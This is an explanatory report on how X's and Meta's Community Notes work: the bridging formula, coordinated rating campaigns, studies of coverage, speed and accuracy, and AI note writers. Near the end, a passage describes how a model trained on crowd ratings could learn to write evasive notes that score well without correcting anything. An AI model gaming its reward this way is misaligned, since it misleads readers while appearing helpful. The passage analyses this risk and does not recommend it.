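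Chuai and colleagues also reran the algorithm without opponents' later ratings, and the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most. They conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. The rerun is weak evidence for this, since removing a note's critics will nearly always raise its score, and the algorithm is supposed to count opposition from the other side. Opponents also turned against notes that cited high-quality websites, which is better evidence because it shows that bad sourcing can't be the whole explanation.

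Note statuses lock after two weeks, according to a contributor's summary of X's guide preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023). X's *Introduction* says that the seller can ask for an additional review of the note.

### The formula

The algorithm tries to predict every rating that anyone has given:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

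The overall average reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful. The rater's term is higher for generous raters and lower for harsh ones. The product at the end accounts for how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. If a note's viewpoint is +0.4, the prediction rises by 0.4 for a rater at +1 and falls by 0.4 for a rater at −1. The note's own term is the approval that remains after the algorithm accounts for generosity and viewpoint, and the algorithm uses this term to decide whether to show the note.

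The algorithm has no information about who is on the left or the right. It estimates all of these numbers by adjusting them step by step until its predictions fit the ratings as well as possible. If one set of raters keeps approving the notes that another set rejects, giving the two sets viewpoints with opposite signs makes the predictions more accurate. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that which set gets the plus sign is arbitrary. In the United States the axis largely matches party politics, but the algorithm would pick up any division that explained the ratings equally well.

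The fitting minimises this quantity:

loss = sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of the squared average, rater terms and note terms) + 0.03 × (sum of the squared viewpoints)

The last two parts are penalties that keep the numbers small unless the ratings justify larger ones. The penalty on a note's own term is five times the penalty on its viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint whenever possible.

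This matters most for a note that only one side has rated. Suppose all its raters have a viewpoint of +1 and call it helpful. The overall average on X is about 0.17, according to Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. The note's own term and its viewpoint must together supply the other 0.83, and the ratings don't determine the split. Equal penalties would give each about 0.42, but the actual penalties split it one to five, so the note's own term is only 0.14.

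The published version of the algorithm ran in several steps:

1. Leave out notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10.
2. Fit the formula and give each note a provisional status.
3. Remove raters whose early ratings matched the provisional status less than 66% of the time, as well as people who had written too many unhelpful notes.
4. Fit the formula again with the remaining raters and give each note its final status.

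Step 3 removed roughly half of the raters in the trial. A note counted as Helpful if its own term was at least 0.40, and as Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or less. The basic threshold for Helpful was still 0.40 in the code that X published in June 2025. Truong and colleagues list a further condition, that the note's viewpoint must be between −0.5 and 0.5. X has since added exceptions and pilots, including a new way of combining scores in November 2025, so the 0.40 threshold is no longer the whole rule. X also runs several variations of the model and reconciles their results into one status.

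### Two notes compared

An example shows how the formula differs from a vote. It ignores the penalties and sets every rater's own term to zero and the overall average to 0.3. A hundred people rate two notes, 90 with a viewpoint of +1 and 10 with a viewpoint of −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger group | 90% (81 people) | 80% (72 people) |
| Approval in the smaller group | 10% (1 person) | 70% (7 people) |
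| Total votes | 82 | 79 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Note's own term | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

Note A's numbers come from two equations, one for each group:

0.9 = 0.3 + own term + viewpoint

0.1 = 0.3 + own term − viewpoint

Adding them gives 1.0 = 0.6 + 2 × own term, so A's own term is 0.2. The same steps give 0.45 for B. A wins the vote, but the algorithm attributes most of A's support to the larger group's viewpoint, so only B appears.

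In this example, a note's own term is 0.3 less than the average of the two groups' approval rates, so it doesn't depend on the groups' sizes and would be the same with 50 people in each. Twitter's first rule for Birdwatch recommended any note that at least 84% of its raters found helpful. Neither note passes that test, but A would pass with two more approvals from the larger group. Under the bridging formula, those approvals would raise its own term only from 0.20 to 0.21.

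The formula doesn't require a majority on both sides, though. The two approval rates have to add up to at least 140%, so a note that everyone in one group likes needs approval from only 40% of the other.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The formula doesn't measure whether a note is true. Agreement between opponents is still some evidence of truth, and better evidence than agreement between allies, because when one side wants a false claim to be true, the other side will often be suspicious of it. But this protects only against errors that follow the division the algorithm has learned. If both sides share a mistake, a note that repeats it passes. In 1950, for example, if someone had correctly written that human cells have 46 chromosomes, a note saying the number was 48 would have done very well, because raters of every political view would have found 48 in their textbooks.

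Contributors also use the same sources as everyone else. De la Fuente and colleagues cite a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita, in which fact-checkers were the third most used kind of reference in notes. If a health agency makes an error, fact-checkers repeat it, and contributors cite the fact-checkers, then agreement among raters adds little evidence that the note is correct. A critic who turns to Community Notes to avoid institutional errors may therefore still find some of them there.

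Community Notes can also fail in the opposite way, by hiding a true note that one side rejects. Suppose 95% of one group and 30% of the other approve a note saying that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. In the simplified example, the note's own term is (0.95 + 0.30) / 2 − 0.3 = 0.325, so it stays hidden. Better studies would change the result only if they changed some raters' minds. An assistant that treated a missing note as a sign that a post was sound would therefore be misled most often on divisive subjects.

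Raters also judge helpfulness, which includes tone and clarity. Wojcik and colleagues wanted this because readers may ignore an accurate note that sounds combative. X has added one check aimed more directly at accuracy. Raters can give "Incorrect" as a reason for their rating. Under documentation from March (X, 2025), a note must meet a higher threshold if surprisingly many raters who would not normally be expected to mark it "Incorrect" do so. This can catch a popular note with a factual error, but only if some raters recognize the error.

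The rater filter has a related weakness. It keeps people whose ratings match a note's eventual status and drops people whose ratings don't, so someone who is right when both sides are wrong looks like a bad rater. The system partly selects people who agree and then uses their agreement as evidence, which is similar to the problem with counting a guru's followers.

The single axis is another simplification. Twitter's team tried adding a second dimension of viewpoint, but it barely improved predictions, lowering the typical error from 0.076 to 0.073. Goyal and colleagues add that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But in a country where region, religion and economics divide people in different ways, a model with one axis could place two people on opposite sides even though they share the prejudice that matters for a particular note.

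### Coordinated rating

Anyone who can organise enough raters can try to push a note below the threshold for display. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that an account called Shadow of Ezra had posted without credible evidence. The note reached Helpful status after about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it, because 30% of displayed notes disappear anyway. Reporters found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another one.

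The formula makes some attackers more effective than others. If three more people reject note B in the example above, the result depends on what the algorithm believes about them:

| Who the three people seem to be | B's own term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the larger group | 0.44 | Yes |
| Newcomers with a viewpoint of zero | 0.39 | No |
| Members of the smaller group | 0.37 | No |

The algorithm can attribute part of the larger group's disapproval to viewpoint, but it can't do the same for a rater in the middle. Goyal and colleagues point out that the penalties make every new rater look neutral until enough ratings show otherwise, which gives newcomers undue influence. Members of a small group have even more influence, because each makes up a larger share of their side. Attacks are harder in practice, because an account that rejects every note soon gets a low rater term, which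 cancels part of its effect, and the filter may remove the account altogether.

Truong and colleagues tested the filter against sabotage by running X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently voted down every note they found helpful, the algorithm showed no helpful notes. The filter caught most of the saboteurs below that level, but above it they shifted the consensus so far that their own ratings matched it and the filter failed to detect them. Saboteurs who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of the raters to suppress all of those notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. As few as 5% could be enough when honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side.

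These percentages are hard to apply to X. With 1.3 million contributors, 12% would be about 156,000 people, more than most campaigns could recruit. But the simulated saboteurs were spread across all the notes, and a campaign against one note needs only a share of that note's raters. The simulation also let the saboteurs rate any note they came across, whereas X tries to control who joins and when ratings take effect.

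Several of X's rules make attacks harder. Requiring a phone number and six months on the platform slows down anyone creating accounts in bulk. X publishes rating data with a 48-hour delay, and the filter as first published counted only ratings made before a note had a status, so a saboteur can't easily build a good record by copying results. The model that can delay a note for up to three hours checks whether the ratings arrived in bursts and how they divide among positive, neutral and negative viewpoints. This helps against a rush of friendly ratings for a bad note, but it helps less when a good note is attacked after it has appeared. Every delay also gives a false post more time to spread.

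Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater a weight:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's term + (rater's weight × note's term) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X's basic model gives every rater a weight of 1. The proposed model gives a rater a high weight if, after allowing for viewpoint, her ratings tend to follow the model's term for each note, and a weight near zero otherwise. In a test on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the basic model's accuracy on notes with many ratings. Simulated attacks also moved the targeted notes' scores much less. There is no independent record of which notes were true, so "accuracy" here can only mean consistency with the rest of the ratings. The method would make decisions faster, which is valuable in itself, and harder to rig, but it would be no better at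 catching a mistake that most good raters shared.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes displayed from one side. In their simulations, an attack reduced the share of targeted notes displayed from about 20% to 1%. X could watch for such a fall without knowing which notes were true, but it would need to classify the notes by side correctly, and the algorithm's estimates of viewpoint become less reliable during an attack.

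### Meta's version

Meta's system, which replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States, follows the same principle. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, a note appears when enough contributors who normally disagree find it helpful, and the system uses only their past ratings to determine who normally disagrees.

| | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | People active for six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record | Adults with an account over six months old, in good standing, with a verified phone number or two-factor authentication |
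| Rating options | Helpful, somewhat helpful, not helpful | Helpful, not helpful |
| Ratings needed before a person's ratings count | 10 in the published version | 10 |
| When the status locks | After two weeks | After two weeks |
| What the post's author can do | Request another review | Request another review, by different contributors |
| What outsiders can inspect | The code, the notes and the ratings | A selection of published notes |

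Each of Meta's notes must link to a source and can't be longer than 500 characters. Unlike a "false" rating under the old programme, a note doesn't reduce how many people see the post.

Truong and colleagues say that Meta adopted the same core algorithm as X. Meta pointed to X's public code when it asked its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, for advice on expanding the programme (Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request*, 2025). Meta also explained in the request that a note doesn't need a fixed number of raters to be shown, because the number depends on who rates it and how many people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta hasn't published its own code or ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses a bar of 0.40, how it filters raters or how many saboteurs its system could withstand.

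## How well Community Notes works

X publishes the notes, ratings and code behind Community Notes, so outsiders can study it more closely than most fact-checking programmes. They have found that the notes the public sees are mostly accurate, and that people share a post less once a note appears on it. But most false posts never get a note, and many notes appear after most of the sharing has happened.

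### How many false posts get a note

About two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard reported that 93.1% of the false election posts it had reviewed on X had no Community Note. AFP's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 13 posts had notes but does not give the total. If those 13 make up the other 6.9%, NewsGuard reviewed 188 or 189 posts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of 27 false claims had no notes, so the 13 posts with notes apparently all spread the other four.

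NewsGuard's staff chose these posts, so the figure is not a rate for everything false on X. The sample may still include most of what NewsGuard had found there. NewsGuard's election tracker listed 382 appearances of 27 false claims on 12 platforms, 55% of them (about 210) on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). NewsGuard has a stake in the result because it sells ratings by professional journalists, which compete with crowd systems. AFP does too, because it checks facts for Meta outside the United States.

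Before the 2024 presidential election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued the year before, found that 209 of 283 misleading election posts (74%) displayed no accurate note (Fortune, 2024). The two figures don't show that X got worse, because the groups chose their samples separately and probably by different rules.

With coverage this low, an assistant can infer almost nothing from a missing note. Suppose that 20% of the election posts it retrieves are false, that 93.1% of the false ones have no note and that true ones never have one. Among posts without a note, the share that is false is

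(0.20 × 0.931) / (0.20 × 0.931 + 0.80) ≈ 18.9%

which is barely lower than the 20% it started with.

Coverage on Meta's platforms seems to be lower still. Mantzarlis found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about a children's vaccine, nicotine pouches and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its system is newer than X's and that, on a given day, it adds notes to twice as many posts as it labelled under its US fact-checking programme.

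Both sides can be right if volunteers correct different posts from the ones AFP picks, because this test counts only notes on AFP's picks. Mantzarlis was also the first director of the IFCN, whose members lost Meta's US contracts. But Meta's comparison probably leaves out copies of posts. The company says it publishes about 240 notes a day, whereas in March 2020 the old programme's matching software helped to put warnings on about 40 million COVID-19 posts. Unless Meta attaches each note to a very large number of posts, users are seeing far fewer labels than they did then.

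Volunteers do seem to choose different posts to check than professionals do. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) covers 6,519 notes that Facebook, Instagram and Threads displayed between October 4 and November 3, 2026. An AI model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as about US politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of those, so the count is approximate. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to rate. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, had found something similar in notes on the 2024 election, when posts about celebrity endorsements attracted the most notes.

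This collection contains only notes that people could see, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of coverage for the election. Mantzarlis had to take the notes from a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard. According to Meta's Oversight Board, the company had promised to publish data comparable to X's but had not done so by the election.

X sometimes displays no note on a false post even when volunteers have proposed several. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before it updated Pratt's. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on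 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, but X displayed none of them.

Nearly all of these notes had enough ratings, but the raters disagreed. The Trump administration's own US attorney in Los Angeles said the claim was false, but even that did not settle the matter. DiResta concludes that a political faction with a strong motive to believe something can veto its correction. DiResta worked on a 2020 project that reported election rumours to social media companies, so she is not a neutral observer of what replaced that approach, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the count. One rumour can't show how common such vetoes are. DiResta thinks the system works very well on scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, which no party has a reason to defend.

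### How soon notes appear and what they change

In the first large study of Community Notes' effect on sharing, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) compared posts from before and after Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. They found no evidence that misleading posts got fewer reposts or likes afterwards, and suspected that the notes came too late. Comparing whole periods can easily miss an effect on the minority of posts that get a note, so later researchers followed individual posts.

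*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts for which somebody proposed a note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the average followed the same course as the real post until its note appeared. If the real post then got 600 more reposts and its synthetic control got 1,000, they estimated that the note had prevented 400. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour.

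| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns differ because a note can't undo reposts that have already happened:

total reduction = reduction after the note × share of reposts still to come

For reposts, 11.6 / 46.1 is about 25%, so a typical note appeared after roughly three-quarters of the reposts. Slaughter and colleagues also divided the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The third column below is calculated from the other two figures in each row.

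| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Share of reposts still to come | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

In the slowest group, later views rose by 13.6% and later replies by 27.0%, so the note seems to have drawn attention to posts that people had stopped reading. The posts in the four groups may also differ in other ways, so speed may not be the only cause of the results in the table.

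A larger study by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, had the same main finding. It examined 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and compared those with a displayed note to similar posts without one. Reposts fell by 61.2% after a note appeared, but by only 14.9% when reposts from before the note are included. The median note took 18.1 hours to appear, while a typical post with a note got half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within about six hours. The researchers estimate that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 52.3%.

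The studies disagree less than the figures of 46.1% and 61.2% suggest, because they cover different periods and follow posts for different lengths of time. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, Chuai's team had earlier estimated the fall at 46% to 55%.

Notes also lead some people to delete their posts. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes just cleared X's display threshold of 0.40 with posts whose notes just missed it, since those notes probably differ little in quality. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher for posts with a displayed note. If 10% of the posts would otherwise have been deleted, that would raise the share to about 18%.

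These effects come from users' own decisions, since X's recommendation algorithm doesn't demote posts for having notes. The effects were weaker for posts about health or politics and for accounts with many followers, which seriously limits how well notes can counter a prominent politician or a health official.

None of these results measure belief, and Slaughter and colleagues warn that people may stop sharing a claim in public but still believe it. They also could not test whether seeing notes on some posts makes readers more likely to trust false posts without them. X has reported that in its own experiments, users who saw a note on a misleading post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it. X has an interest in that result, but the academic studies, which used public data, found effects at least as large.

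### Whether the notes are right

Mathew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues published the best-known test of accuracy in *JAMA* in 2024. They found 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccination among 45,783 notes from the year to December 2023, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that they drew a random sample of 205 and that the graders included an infectious disease doctor and a virologist. The graders judged 97.5% of the sample (200 notes) entirely accurate, 2% (four) partially accurate and 0.5% (one) inaccurate. Before discussing their differences, they had agreed on accuracy 96% of the time.

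This is a very good result for unpaid volunteers, but it probably describes only the notes that passed the rating process. The year's total of 45,783 notes is too low to include every proposal, since Slaughter and colleagues found 40,078 posts with proposed notes in little more than three months. Most of the notes also dealt with obvious misinformation, such as conspiracy theories and invented side effects. An assistant can give considerable weight to a displayed note on a vaccine myth, but the result is little guide to notes on closely contested scientific questions. The team has since promoted the system in Sensible Medicine's *X's Community Notes Are a Model for Public Health Success*, though it did so after seeing these results.

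*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, by Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021; a different Allen), tested whether ordinary people can judge articles as well as professionals can. The study used 207 articles that Facebook's software had picked out as widely shared, possibly false, or about health or civic matters. Three fact-checkers researched each article, and 1,128 Americans rated 20 articles each after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers formed groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared their average ratings with the fact-checkers'.

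The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ratings from groups of eight laypeople who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' ratings, and ratings from groups of 12 who couldn't see it had a correlation of 0.57. Neither was significantly lower than 0.62. For groups of 22 who could see the publisher's name, the correlation was 0.66.

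This comparison flatters the crowd a little. The researchers measured the crowd against the average of the three fact-checkers, and an average is steadier than any one person's ratings. A fourth fact-checker whose ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each of the others' would be expected to reach

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

against their average, which is better than the 22 laypeople did. The laypeople still came close, and they spent far less time on each article. They did best on the articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, which was only about half of them.

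The experiment is limited evidence about X because the researchers assigned articles at random and balanced the groups, so nobody could recruit friends or choose to rate only an opponent's posts. The laypeople also did slightly better when they knew the publisher, so some of their success came from deferring to reputable sources.

Notes can also be wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes one on MSNBC footage of a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. The note led people to accuse the channel of manipulation, but NewsGuard and the BBC both confirmed that the footage was from the October 2025 protest. People had shared a screenshot of the note before enough contributors had rated it, so it spread without passing the bridging algorithm. In the Los Angeles case, eight of the 60 proposed notes defended the false claim, and the algorithm kept those hidden along with the correct ones.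 An assistant that finds a note in a screenshot should look up its status before relying on it.

### Whose posts get notes

In a 2022 study of the Birdwatch trial, Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that contributors tended to write notes on posts by people whose politics they opposed, a finding Chuai, Tian and colleagues later cited. Contributors also rated notes by political opponents as less helpful. The bridging algorithm is designed to correct for this bias in ratings, but it can't correct for bias in which posts contributors choose to write notes on, because it only scores notes that have already been written.

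Writing notes on opponents' posts isn't necessarily harmful. People who dislike a politician have a good motive to look for that politician's mistakes, and if both sides have enough contributors, both sides' mistakes will be found. Problems arise when one side has more writers, or when a false claim appeals to everyone and nobody has a motive to check it.

In 2025 Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand reported in *PNAS* that notes had marked 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats as misleading. They found no sign that X had many more Republicans than Democrats. Conservative critics have attributed similar gaps in fact-checkers' ratings to the fact-checkers' politics. That explanation is weaker here, because a note needs some support from people who usually disagree with its writer. It could still be partly true if left-leaning contributors propose more notes, since some accurate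 notes on Democrats' posts might then never be written. The result is good evidence that the individual notes weren't simply partisan, but weaker evidence of how much each party misleads.

Left-leaning and right-leaning readers both seem to respond to notes. In the 2026 study by Chuai's team, a note cut reposts by 62.5% among left-leaning users and 62.6% among right-leaning users. Slaughter and colleagues found a larger fall for right-leaning posts (55.1%) than for left-leaning ones (41.8%), although earlier research had led them to expect the opposite.

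### How much the crowd relies on professionals

Some people support Community Notes because they want ordinary users to replace fact-checkers and official bodies. The sources cited in the notes suggest that this has happened only in part. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein et al., 2025) used language models to sort a large collection of notes by topic and cited sources. It found that notes cited professional fact-checks up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Notes on posts that belonged to a wider misinformation narrative were about twice as likely as other notes to cite a fact-check.

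Fact-checks are a small share of the sources cited in notes, but most of the other sources are also authorities. In the *JAMA* sample, 49% of notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets and fact-checkers, and 7% cited sources such as blogs and tabloids. Volunteers usually apply an established body's existing findings to a particular post.

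A Community Note that cites a fact-check is useful because the fact-check may deal with a claim in general, while the note addresses the post a reader is looking at. Contributors also use some independent judgement in choosing which source to cite. But an assistant that finds a fact-check and a note citing it shouldn't count them as two sources.

If volunteers depend on professional fact-checking, platforms that cut it off will also affect the notes. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) argues that notes should complement professional fact-checking, partly because volunteers have no training, pay or support when they handle violent material. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds, has also said that notes are not an adequate replacement. The evidence so far favours this view, although nobody has measured whether notes get worse when fact-checkers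 publish less.

### Whether notes shorten official errors

Notes have corrected official bodies. On November 1, 2022, the White House posted that older Americans were getting their biggest increase in Social Security payments in ten years "through President Biden's leadership". A note pointed out that the payments rise automatically with inflation under a law that President Nixon signed in 1972. The White House deleted the post the next day. The crowd was relying on a law that another part of the government had administered for decades, and no expert disputed the facts.

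Entrenchment concerns a different kind of error, one that the responsible experts themselves uphold. The studies of Community Notes can't show how well it corrects such errors, because they relied on professionals for the right answers. NewsGuard tested whether the crowd corrected posts that its own journalists had judged false, and Mantzarlis did the same with posts that AFP had debunked. The *JAMA* graders judged notes by the science as experts understood it, so they would have counted a note as accurate even if it repeated an error common to the whole field. The four notes they called "partially accurate" probably matter most to critics, because those dealt with conclusions that scientists still dispute, but four notes are too few to show much.

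The two COVID-19 cases are not evidence of how well Community Notes works, because the WHO and Facebook had both changed their positions before the general public could see notes.

A researcher could use X's public data to test whether Community Notes contradicts authoritative sources' false statements before those sources withdraw them, though no such study seems to exist. The researcher would list statements that health agencies, statistical offices and fact-checkers posted and later withdrew, find notes that had contradicted them, and count how many days before each withdrawal somebody proposed the notes and X displayed them. The search would also have to cover statements that turned out to be right, since a crowd that objected to everything would also have objected to the errors. If notes on the errors often appeared months early and notes on correct statements were rare, critics would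 have good evidence for relying on the crowd.

Until somebody studies how well notes correct official errors, there is reason to expect only modest results. If an error suits one party, its supporters can keep a note hidden, as Pratt's apparently did with the vote count. If both parties and most experts share the error, contributors will have trouble finding a source that raters accept. Notes are most likely to help when a public record plainly contradicts an official claim and neither side much wants to defend it.

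## Combining AI systems with crowd ratings

X has tried to get notes onto more posts sooner by letting AI programs write them, while only people rate them. The first AI writer joined in September 2025. A year later, 86% more notes reached Helpful status each day, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also makes Grok.

### Admission, quotas and the shortage of ratings

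Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can build an AI writer, provided the account isn't already a Community Notes contributor. X first tests the writer on 50 notes that raters don't see. At least 95% of these notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. In the last test, a model trained on past ratings predicts whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started this process, 32 had published notes and 19 were still active.

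None of these tests checks whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. Some developers add such a check themselves. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes an AI note writer, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that reads the linked page to confirm that it supports the note, because language models sometimes invent links.

Once X has admitted a writer, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

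hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

If raters judge eight of an AI writer's last ten decided notes Not Helpful, its limit drops to two notes a day. Most people would struggle under these rules. Among human notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% reach Helpful and 9.0% reach Not Helpful. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would earn an AI writer about five notes a day.

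X rations notes because AI writers can produce far more of them than volunteers can rate. *Supernotes*, a 2024 paper discussed below, found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites this figure and proposes changing how X selects notes instead of adding more.

The quota also gives developers a reason to keep their AI writers away from politics. An accurate note on a divisive post may never get helpful ratings from both sides, and each such failure lowers the writer's hit rate. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan expects a writer built to address political misinformation to get low helpfulness ratings. A developer who wanted the largest quota would do better to target posts about miracle cures or old photographs.

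SpaceXAI runs the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, under the same rules that apply to other AI writers. A model first estimates whether a note on a post could reach Helpful status, and the writer skips posts where this seems unlikely. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes. Other models reject weak drafts, partly by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. After submission, another model checks the ratings every minute and withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

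This process uses volunteers' time efficiently. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status but took up only 22% of all ratings. However, it misses some posts worth correcting. In the largest feed that X supplies to AI writers, the first model discarded about a quarter of the posts on which people wrote successful notes.

### Training a model on the crowd's ratings

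*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed going further by training models on the ratings. Three of its authors worked on Community Notes at X. In their method, one model learns to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft. The bridging formula turns those predictions into a score, and the developer trains a second model to write drafts that score higher. SpaceXAI has since done something similar by giving one of the Community Writer's two Grok models extra training on what people found helpful.

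The trained model could learn tact, which would be useful, but it could also learn to avoid the question. The table applies the simplified formula from the earlier comparison of two notes, where a note's own term is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.3. The example uses invented approval rates and a post claiming that vaccines cause autism.

| Draft note | Approval on one side | Approval on the other | Note's own term |
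|---|---|---|---|
| "False. Large studies have found no link." | 95% | 30% | 0.325 |
| "Many parents worry about this. Large studies have looked for a link and found none." | 85% | 65% | 0.45 |
| "Parents with questions about vaccines can talk to a doctor." | 80% | 75% | 0.475 |

X would hide the first note because it scores below 0.40, and show the second, which makes the same correction more politely. But training would push the model towards the third, which scores highest even though it doesn't correct anything.

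Li and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest also rewarding drafts that try a new style or approach. They are more worried about notes that are persuasive but wrong, since a capable model could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They propose having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that raters see the weak points before they decide. But if both AI systems rely on the same mistaken source, neither is likely to point out the error.

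### How AI notes compare with human ones

The AI writers did better in the largest independent comparison. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, 31,464 of them by AI writers. Purnell did the analysis for the R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
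|---|---|---|
| Share displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share rated Helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

These figures probably exaggerate the difference in quality. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write notes on anything, including posts that hardly anyone will see. The second row also leaves out notes on which raters stayed divided, so a writer's figure there doesn't fall when raters split over its notes on political posts. Some AI writers may also have raised their figure if they were already withdrawing notes that were about to fail.

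Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer for three months and looking at human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, which seems to reverse Purnell's result. But the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for the human notes).

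Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. When the ratings differed, people preferred the AI note 54% of the time, a small but real advantage.

Raters' stated reasons suggest that the AI notes' advantage comes from sourcing and tone. Raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative. They marked both kinds as incorrect about equally often. Their main complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

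AI writers can also be faster. According to Miller and colleagues, when the Community Writer and another writer both propose notes on a post, the Community Writer is first 60% of the time. Faster writing can recover only part of the lost time, however, because the process still depends on how quickly other people act. The typical post is about three hours old when it enters the largest feed, and the note then has to wait for ratings.

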